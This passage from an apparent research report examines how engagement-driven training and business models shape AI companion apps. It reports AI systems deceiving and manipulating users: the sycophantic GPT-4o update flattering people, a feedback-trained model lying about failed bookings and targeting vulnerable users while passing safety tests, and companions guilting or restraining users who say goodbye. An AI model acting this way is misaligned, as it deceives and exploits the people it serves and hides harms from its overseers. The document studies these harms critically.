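Most of these benefits don't depend on making engagement the goal. The largest improvement in steerability came before the public launch, when annotators were marking and rewriting replies that broke character. A company could keep those labels, and the ones for needless refusals, while judging each version by something other than how much people use it. The training also made the model worse at mathematics. V7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was built on, though few people choose a companion for its mathematical ability.

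### What a seven-day test leaves out

The appendix to *CharacterFlywheel* tracks 34 measures across the 15 versions, including engagement, refusals, reply length, emojis and scores on school mathematics. None of them measures users' wellbeing. The closest, "positive sentiment", describes the chatbot's replies rather than the user's mood. Nie and colleagues describe the product as a place for entertainment, social connection and wellbeing, but the only data they report on these is usage data.

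Seven days is also too short to see much of what could go wrong. Users may enjoy a new version in the first week because it is new, and the appeal of a warm chatbot can fade over a few weeks. Lost sleep, neglected friends and growing dependence would take longer to appear, and some of them would raise the message count and be mistaken for success. Averages also hide differences between users. A version could help most people slightly and harm a few heavy users badly, and both effects might raise depth.

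A longer test would solve only part of this problem. Chai followed its users for thirty days, which was long enough to see whether they came back but not whether they were better off. To find out whether they were better off, a company would have to ask them, and preferably keep some users on an older version for months as a comparison.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days, even though it had passed tests with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in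 check.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it decided to launch the update based on those results.

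The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and the company calls part of it an "early assessment". Outsiders can't check how much the thumbs data contributed compared with the other changes. But the main point is fairly credible because it is embarrassing for OpenAI. The A/B test correctly showed that people liked the model, and OpenAI treated that as a reason to release it.

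OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. Letting these concerns block a launch is probably more important than the new weighting, because long-term satisfaction is hard to measure and a company could easily end up using retention instead.

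Ratings also don't capture regret that comes later. In the Claude conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users sent romantic or family messages the chatbot had written for them and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up on the draft would still have counted in its favour. The researchers also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It still sometimes gave the higher score to the reply more likely to distort a user's beliefs or choices.

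### When a chatbot learns whom it can mislead

Training on users' reactions could produce manipulation and deception, which are worse than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The four settings included therapy-style conversations and a booking service. The same Llama model played the users in three settings, and GPT-4o-mini played them in the fourth.

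Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, where users wanted approval for things like drug use or theft, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, users couldn't see errors and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned one, so it learned to tell them that a failed booking had gone through.

When the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way and had the rest reward sound advice, the chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2%.

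A calculation with invented numbers shows why training would produce such a strategy. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable. Sound advice earns a thumbs-up from 90% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets a thumbs-up 88.6% of the time. One that encourages vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice gets one 90.0% of the time. In an A/B test, the second chatbot would look like a modest improvement.

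Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change, and the usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data to the training material did little to stop the harmful replies, even when it made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began persuading users not to book.

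All of these users were simulated, and they gave the ratings that the researchers' prompts called for. The descriptions of the vulnerable users often hinted that they were gullible or dependent, though the effect remained when the researchers removed those hints. Williams and colleagues argue that the result holds as long as a few real users reward harmful replies, which seems likely. It is less clear whether a company's other reward signals would outweigh those few. The heart-reaction experiment used real people, and its known side effects were excess cheerfulness, needless goodbyes and lower scores for helpfulness and safety. But the researchers looked at averages and samples of replies, which could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users. A companion's memory may also hold months of notes on who is lonely or easily persuaded, which is far more information than the chatbot in the simulation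 had.

Recent evidence complicates the idea that sycophancy begins with preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. It tested whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or protected a user's self-image.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
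|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
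| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models became much more protective of users' self-image during fine-tuning on examples. The four training datasets that most strongly activated each model's internal representation of sycophancy were all fine-tuning examples.

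These models were trained with published research recipes, and none was a companion app tuned on its own users' reactions, so the study doesn't rule out the thumbs-up signal as a cause of people-pleasing in GPT-4o. Both explanations can be right, since a model may learn to please people from the examples it imitates, and rewards from users may then strengthen the habit. A company that stopped training on thumbs-ups would still need to check the example replies it trains the model to imitate.

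## How companion products make money and prolong use

Training a companion to keep people talking makes commercial sense only if the extra conversation brings in more money than it costs, which it did not at Character.AI. According to a sworn statement its chief executive gave a bankruptcy court in October 2026, about 12 million people used the app each month, and active users spent an average of about two hours a day on it. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026).

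Demand for companion apps has grown quickly. They took in $150 million on mobile devices between January and March 2026, over 12 times their total for the same months of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Whether heavy use helps or hurts a company financially depends on how it charges and what each reply costs.

### What companies charge for

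Subscribers pay the same fee however much they write, so the company needs them to stay attached enough to renew. According to CostBench's *Character.ai Free Plan 2026* (2026), Character.AI's c.ai+ subscription costs $9.99 a month, removes ads, and adds better memory, newer models and unlimited voice calls.

Replika reserves some features for subscribers, including role-play, voice calls and the choice of relationship. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, a note for investors, estimates that Replika made $24 million to $30 million from roughly 2 million monthly users, or $12 to $15 per user. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that Character.AI made about $30 million from roughly 20 million users, or $1.50 per user. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that Replika made much more per user.

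Companion apps can sell extras at the moment a user wants them. Character.AI sells a virtual currency called Charms, which users can also earn through daily tasks and spend on extra images or on skipping ads, according to a guide from the phone company Vodafone. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in March 2026 the app began limiting how often some free users could "swipe" for a different reply, offering them more swipes for Charms and unlimited swipes with a subscription. People often swipe because a reply has disappointed them, so a company that charges for swipes could earn more from slightly worse replies. There is no sign that Character.AI has done this, and the limit also saves computing power.

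Companies that sell advertising have a financial reason to prolong sessions, since a longer session has room for more ads. Character.AI introduced ads in mid-2025, and its monthly ad income grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. On Google Play's *Character AI* page, the company told an annoyed reviewer that ads keep the app free and that Charms would buy an hour without them.

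Companies can also make money from chat data outside the chat. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its other apps, though not in every country and not for topics such as health or religion. Meta can then earn money from a conversation about hiking by showing the user an ad for boots on Instagram, so it benefits when users disclose more about themselves. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* points out that Meta can also afford to give AI characters away because they keep people inside its larger products.

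Smaller companies may sell their users' data. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots, which found that over 90% sold user data to third parties. One of the chatbots collected information about sexual health and prescribed medication.

OpenAI earns most of its consumer revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, but in January 2026 it said it would test ads for Americans on its free and $8-a-month Go plans. It said that a conversation's topic could influence which ads appeared, but that it would not sell conversations to advertisers or show ads near subjects such as mental health.

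Companion apps also charge for sexual content, which Muldoon and Parke list among the paid extras. In July 2025, xAI launched its companion character Ani for subscribers on a $30-a-month plan, and testers quoted by thezvi said the character steered conversations towards sex. OpenAI's chief executive said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults that December, but the company then postponed it.

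### What each reply costs

A company that runs a feed spends almost nothing to show an existing video to one more person, so nearly every extra minute of scrolling is profitable if it contains an ad. A company that runs a companion has to pay for the computing that generates each reply, whether or not the user pays for the reply.

A rough estimate puts Character.AI's computing cost at 23 cents per thousand queries. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS, or about $231,000 a day, and Sacra reports that it handles more than a billion queries a day. The true cost of a reply could be lower, because the bill may include training and video, or higher, because the app may send the model several queries for one message and the traffic figure may be out of date.

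The table uses this estimate to show monthly revenue per user after computing costs. The ad column uses ad revenue of 0.008 cents per message, which is Character.AI's ad income for August divided by the month's queries, at a billion a day. The last column uses an invented computing cost 50 times higher, which might apply to a much larger model that reads a long history before each reply.

| Messages a day | Free user with ads | Subscriber at $9.99 | Subscriber using the expensive model |
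|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −$0.09 | +$9.85 | +$3.09 |
| 200 | −$0.90 | +$8.61 | −$59.01 |
| 2,000 | −$9.00 | −$3.81 | −$680.01 |

A subscriber using the ordinary model would have to send more than 1,400 messages a day to cost the company more than the subscription fee, which hardly anyone could do. With the expensive model, it takes only more than 29 messages a day. Long memory and the newest models make a companion more appealing, but they also make a devoted subscriber more likely to lose the company money, so it has good reason to limit these features or charge extra for them.

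Character.AI's bigger problem was its free users. If every subscriber paid $9.99, its August subscription revenue came from about 280,000 people, or 2.3% of its monthly users. Ads brought in about 21 cents per free user, while computing cost an average of 58 cents per user, so every additional hour of free chat increased its losses.

Longer conversations would be profitable if each message earned more from ads than it cost. If an advertiser pays $2 for a thousand views, one ad earns 0.2 cents, enough to cover the cost of about nine messages. At that rate, an app would profit from longer conversations if it showed an ad every five messages, but lose money on them if it showed one every 20.

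Cheaper computing could also give Character.AI more reason to prolong use. Sacra reports that an improvement in January 2026 halved the company's cost per token. If costs fell by another two-thirds, its existing ads would roughly cover its computing, and it would have the same reason as a social media company to lengthen every session.

With subscriptions, long conversations raise revenue only indirectly, by making people more likely to renew. Someone who sends 20 messages a day and stays for a year brings in $118 after computing costs on the ordinary model, compared with $26 for someone who sends 200 a day and leaves after three months. The company therefore earns most from subscribers who are attached to the companion but don't talk to it very much.

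Forecasts of advertising revenue have looked optimistic so far. Muldoon and Parke cite a 2024 estimate by Ark Invest, an investment firm, that companion apps earned about 3 cents per hour of use and could earn five times as much, or about 15 cents, with ads like those on social media. At two hours a day per active user, Character.AI would have earned 15 cents an hour only if fewer than 5% of its monthly users opened the app on a typical day, which seems unlikely for an app used so heavily.

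The bankruptcy had other causes as well. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) notes the lawsuits from families of teenagers who died or harmed themselves. But the company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The accounts support this claim, since computing cost about $7 million a month on average and total revenue in August was $5.3 million. Koebler's title goes too far, though, because the accounts show only that one company couldn't support millions of free users. If Character.AI earned Replika's estimated revenue per user, it would more than cover its average computing cost.

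### What makes a companion hard to leave

A social network is hard to leave because its value depends on who else uses it. If Ruth moved from Instagram to a rival, she would have to persuade her friends to move too. Economists call this a network effect. It hardly applies to Sam, because she can start talking to another companion tonight without asking anyone. (Character.AI is a partial exception, since its users write characters for one another.)

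But Ruth would lose the information Sam has about her. Bogen argues that AI companies want this "stickiness" because language models are otherwise fairly interchangeable, and users might leave whenever a competitor releases a better one. On this view, companies have a reason to collect personal information even if they don't sell ads.

A user's history with an app can make it harder to leave, and how much harder depends on how the app stores that history. A user could copy a list of 30 notes into another app in a few minutes, but couldn't do that with a profile that exists only as a string of numbers. thezvi makes this distinction and worries most about systems that learn continually in ways their users can't inspect. He still thinks leaving an AI product will be easier than leaving a social network, because there should be plenty of decent alternatives and users can always start over.

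Starting again is probably harder with a companion than with a work assistant, because the shared history is part of what the user values. When Replika's maker briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of Reddit forums about the app posted suicide prevention information. Those users still had their accounts and histories, but they missed the way their companions had behaved.

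The company decides whether a companion keeps behaving the way its user likes. In 2026 Character.AI replaced several models that people liked, and one user told 404 Media that the new one felt "lobotomized". A change like this makes a shared history less of a reason to stay, because a user whose companion already seems like a stranger has less to lose by leaving.

Character.AI's users may soon learn how valuable their chat histories are to a new owner. On 2 December 2026, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Characters and chat histories would move with the accounts, except those of users under 18. The company stressed that it was not selling data to a data buyer. Forty state attorneys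 general have asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to the sale, and the court plans a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

The sale of Character.ai covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The price comes to about $1.50 per account and also includes the brand and the AI models. If accumulated histories reliably turned users into profitable customers, a buyer should have been willing to pay more, though the lawsuits and computing bills would have lowered any offer.

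### How companions respond to goodbyes

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which creates a last chance to hold their attention. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of chat logs for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and longer conversations were more likely to.

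The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to delay the user's exit.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
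| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included as a contrast. With Flourish, the rate is 31.2%.

Longer sessions bring in more ad revenue, but ads alone don't explain these results. Chai carried ads and had trained its chatbots to keep people talking, yet it had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps other than Flourish. The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed the replies. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether they came from training, the companies' instructions or a side effect of both. On apps with many characters, they may also reflect how users wrote those characters. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

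To measure how such appeals affect people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five appeals taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the same appeals and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

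| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | n/a | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| User is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Leaving will hurt the companion ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
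| Something to miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

Including the 3.2% of replies that ignored the goodbye, the shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one appeal.

Every appeal kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. The paper's best-known result, that manipulation raised engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, refers to an increase from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The ratio is large because the base is very small, and the increase amounts to about three more messages and 82 more seconds.

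Some of those messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, 50 for each appeal. In 75.4% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they replied politely. A message like "I want to say one more thing" strongly invites an answer, unlike a neutral farewell. The experiment therefore shows that these appeals delay people, but not that they lead to longer use over weeks.

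Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use after any of the companion's appeals to stay. Curiosity explained it when the companion hinted that it had more to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, because angry people tended to send a short complaint and leave. When the companion pretended to grab the user's arm, about a third of those who replied reacted negatively ("Are you threatening me?").

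The appeals also worked without a close relationship. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, a hint that there was more to say worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Participants found the prospect of continuing about equally enjoyable whether or not they had received the hint.

The curiosity hook was the most effective appeal and also one of the least risky for a company. People who read it recognised it as somewhat manipulative, but they were no more likely than those who read a neutral farewell to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. Claims of hurt and restraint sharply increased both intentions. These ratings came from people imagining an app they had never used, so they may not predict what attached users would do, but they suggest that users are more likely to quit or warn others over clinginess than over a hint that makes them curious.

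### Daily rewards and unprompted messages

Companies use notifications, daily rewards and messages from the companion to bring people back after they leave the app. They want to increase the number of days on which people open it, a measure Meta calls breadth.

Character.AI users can earn Charms through daily tasks, according to Vodafone. Like streaks on Snapchat and Duolingo, which count consecutive days of use, Charms give people a reason to come back even when they have nothing to say. One Google Play reviewer complained that free users had to pay or "sit around every day getting charms" to avoid the ads.

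Companions can also message users first. Muldoon and Parke describe users who received unprompted messages saying that their companion was "exploring a connection that blurs the lines between friendship and romance". Others received an unrequested voice message, with a note saying that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one. Like the farewell hook, the voice message uses the user's curiosity, but users had to pay to hear it.

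Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Google Play reviews that found roughly 800 reports of Replika introducing sexual content uninvited and ignoring requests to stop, including some from people who wanted only a friend. Reviews overrepresent people with complaints, so they can't show how common this was.

The effect of unprompted messages on use is also unclear. A company could easily measure it with an A/B test, but neither Muldoon and Parke nor the descriptions of Charms include one. An unprompted message costs little to generate, but if it brings back a free user who then chats for two hours, it may cost the company more than it earns.

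### Can competition reward companions that help people?

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion companies' commercial interests conflict with their users' interests. People turn to a companion to feel less lonely, but the company earns more when they stay dependent on the companion, so it can profit by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. As evidence of intent, they point to Replika ads aimed at lonely men and at people who experienced childhood trauma.

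They also think the relationship is unequal, unlike a friendship. The user is emotionally exposed, while the company can change the companion's personality or its price at any time. Because a companion is always available and never demanding, some users may stop practising the skills that human relationships require.

Bogen likewise concludes that AI companies in general need enormous sums for computing, which pushes them towards new ways of making money from what they know about users. She expects weakened regulators to offer little protection. Character.AI fits this account. It once ran without ads, but within about a year of introducing them, it earned nearly half its revenue from them.

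thezvi agrees that companies will use personalisation to maximise engagement by default, and that the version that does so will attract more money. He doesn't think it has to win. A company could build a companion that encourages people to make friends and go outside, earn a good reputation for it, and attract customers who want that. Those who feel exploited can leave, and he expects the harms to appear gradually enough for people to notice and correct them.

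The investor Byrne Hobart replied that users would leave such a companion for "the one who loves them just the way they are". thezvi accepts that some would, but expects many to choose the better product or use both. One of his readers objected that social media had already shown the opposite, citing doomscrolling. The comparison is imperfect because network effects also keep people on social media.

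Neither side's account fits the economics exactly. Muldoon and Parke are right that a subscription company loses revenue when a customer no longer needs it, but a company that pays for every reply doesn't simply want more hours of use. Their argument also covers only dedicated apps, because they think the incentives behind general assistants are markedly different. Many people use general assistants for companionship, and someone who stops confiding in ChatGPT may keep paying for help with work.

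The farewell study counts against thezvi's argument. A company's reputation suffers only from what users notice and mind, and the curiosity hook kept people longest without making them want to quit. Competition might therefore eliminate companions that beg users to stay but leave subtler methods in place, unless the law limits them. The one app in the audit with no manipulative replies was also run as a public benefit corporation, which commits to a social purpose alongside profit, so competition may have had little to do with the absence of such replies.

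A company could test which side is closer to the truth by randomly giving new users either a companion designed to hold their attention or one designed to support their lives outside the product, then tracking their loneliness, renewals and spending for at least a year. If people whose loneliness eased were the ones who cancelled, the paradox would be real, and it would be hard to fund a helpful companion through subscriptions. If they renewed as often as other users, or recommended the product to enough new customers, that would be good evidence for thezvi's view.

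Researchers could also study switching by comparing how often users with long and short histories leave after a price rise, and by testing whether more users leave when they can take their saved memories with them. Character.AI's change of owner could provide such a case within months, but only if the new owner publishes figures on which users stay.

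## Whether more warmth and more personalisation keep raising engagement

A company that wants people to keep talking to its companion can make it warmer or give it more information about each user. Kirk and colleagues tested both approaches in trials with 3,534 British adults. People found the chatbots more appealing as warmth increased to a moderate level, but less appealing beyond that. The advantage of the warmer chatbots also shrank over a month. Giving the chatbot a memory made almost no difference to how people rated it.

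Participants in the trials rated each conversation from 0 (boring) to 100 (engaging) and answered questions about their attachment to the chatbot. The trials did not measure engagement in the commercial sense, meaning how much people would use the chatbot by choice, because participants earned £12 an hour and had to talk to it on a fixed schedule.

### Setting a chatbot's warmth by degrees

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta whose internal workings they could change. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers before it predicts the next word. The researchers added another list, called a steering vector, at one of the middle layers:

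new numbers = original numbers + (λ × steering vector)

They found the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply meant to bond with the user and one meant to stay distant. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the bonding reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant reply more likely.

The multiplier λ (lambda) can be raised or lowered from zero, where the model behaves as usual. If Ruth wrote that she hadn't got the job, a chatbot at −1 might list next steps in formal language. At +1, it might tell her that its heart sank when it read her message and that it remembers how rejection feels.

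Telling the model to be warm would have been simpler, but users can override such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, chatbots with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On a test of sycophancy, it scored 37% at −1.5 and 89% at +1.5, slightly outside the range used in the trials. People with a warmer chatbot therefore probably got more agreement too, and the trials can't fully separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

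In the four-week trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a subject (emotional topics or British policy), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later. Settings were randomly assigned within each trial, but people were not randomly divided between the two trials, so comparisons between one session and four weeks are less reliable than comparisons within either trial.

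### Moderate warmth appeals most, and the appeal fades

People found the chatbot most engaging at around +0.5. They rated it lower at +1, where it showed the most emotion and claimed human experiences. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human.

The table compares the warm settings (above zero) with the cold ones (below zero), on scales from 0 to 100.

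| Measure | Warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Mood just after talking | +2.5 | Faded in the warm groups |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster in the warm ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster in the warm ones |
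| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Warm chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank, and at least half of that change came from people growing to like the cold chatbots rather than tiring of the warm ones. Ratings of warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or slightly more in total.

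If both trends continued in a straight line, the warm version would lose its lead after about eleven more sessions. But such trends often level off, and nobody followed these participants for longer. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's would measure the warm version while its lead was still large.

Emotional topics also made the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates did in the first session, but there was no significant difference over the whole month. People who discussed emotional topics still came to rely on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, and that gap widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

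General chatbots may already be close to the most appealing level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about +0.28. Scores had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points in a similar test. At that pace, the typical model would have passed +0.5 during 2026. This is a rough estimate, and companies may have changed course since.

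### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but research on addiction shows that people can want something they no longer enjoy. A gambler, for example, may feel driven to play long after it has stopped being fun.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average agreement rose by about 2 points a week while warm chatbots became less engaging, so liking and wanting seem to have diverged.

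But most of the increase in sadness came in the fourth week, when the conversations were about to end for good. People may have been reacting to the ending rather than to a craving that had grown all month.

Other results also suggest growing attachment. At the end of the study, the researchers said they would shut the servers down and offered participants a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high after four weeks as after a single session. The effect of warmth on goodbyes is less clear, because people with the coldest chatbots also said goodbye fairly often. Warmth did increase people's interest in future AI companionship after four weeks, but not after one session.

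The researchers then fitted a trend line to each person's liking and wanting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That is a strong label, because the study didn't diagnose dependence in anyone and grouped people only by whether their wanting and liking went up or down. Even a slight change could put someone in this group, and the jump in sadness in the final week probably made the group larger.

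The comparison between groups is more informative, because everyone faced the same ending. The number needed to harm is how many people must receive something for one more of them to have a bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

About one more person in every 23 showed the dependency-like pattern with warm chatbots than with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The reported odds imply rates of roughly 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones, so most of those affected would probably have shown the pattern with either kind.

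The number was 11 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with those who had neither (about 27% against 18%). This combination is closest to how people use companions, so its figure matters more than the one for warmth alone.

### No gain in wellbeing after a month

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

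Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health, and the margins of error exclude effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Memory made no difference either. These are averages for a general population, so they can't rule out larger effects on people who are isolated or unwell.

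People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was about the same and the policy group was slightly better off, so the gap doesn't show that emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that these conversations took up time that people could have spent on something better.

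That explanation depends on the weaker comparison between the two trials. The reported gain for the policy group, 0.09, is also unusually close to the bottom of its stated range of 0.08 to 0.25, so one of those figures may be a misprint.

### A memory that people noticed but did not rate higher

For half of the participants, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and the researchers put the summaries into the chatbot's prompt. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, these participants gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the other half.

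Yet memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging, likeable or helpful. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and AI in general as more conscious (4.5 points).

Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of personalisation. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, warm versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than cold ones. A reply such as "that must have been hard, after everything you've been through" can sound personal without containing any facts about the user. But real memory added about 50 points, so the illusion replaced only part of the personalisation people noticed, and it doesn't explain why the rest had so little effect.

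The trial's design probably explains some of this result. Participants chose from a menu of 25 topics and talked for only a few minutes, so they may rarely have needed the chatbot to remember much. Pay also kept them coming back. They couldn't switch to a rival, so the trial couldn't measure the value of memory if that value lies mainly in making a companion hard to replace.

A later trial was a better test of memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered previous sessions, another group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. People noticed both kinds of personalisation, but neither made them find the chatbot more useful, and their sense of closeness to it grew at about the same rate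 in all three groups.

People may also create much of the sense of a relationship themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 companion users to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had begun to resemble their views of their own companions. This suggests that what a companion has learned about its user may matter less than users think, at least early on.

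A stronger model might still change the result, because current systems remember long relationships poorly. Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, tested four models on simulated companion histories. They correctly answered only 44.4% of questions about how a history had unfolded, and did little better than chance on four-option questions about the user's state. Neither trial tested a companion that could notice in March that Ruth was avoiding the same kind of interview she had avoided in January.

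A longer trial seems more likely to find an effect than one with a stronger model. In five days or four weeks, a companion can store little that a user couldn't repeat in a minute. The best test would, with informed consent, randomly switch off memory for some new users of a real app and compare how many in each group still used it after a year. Companies could run this test, but none of these researchers had access to such data.

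### Training a model for one person

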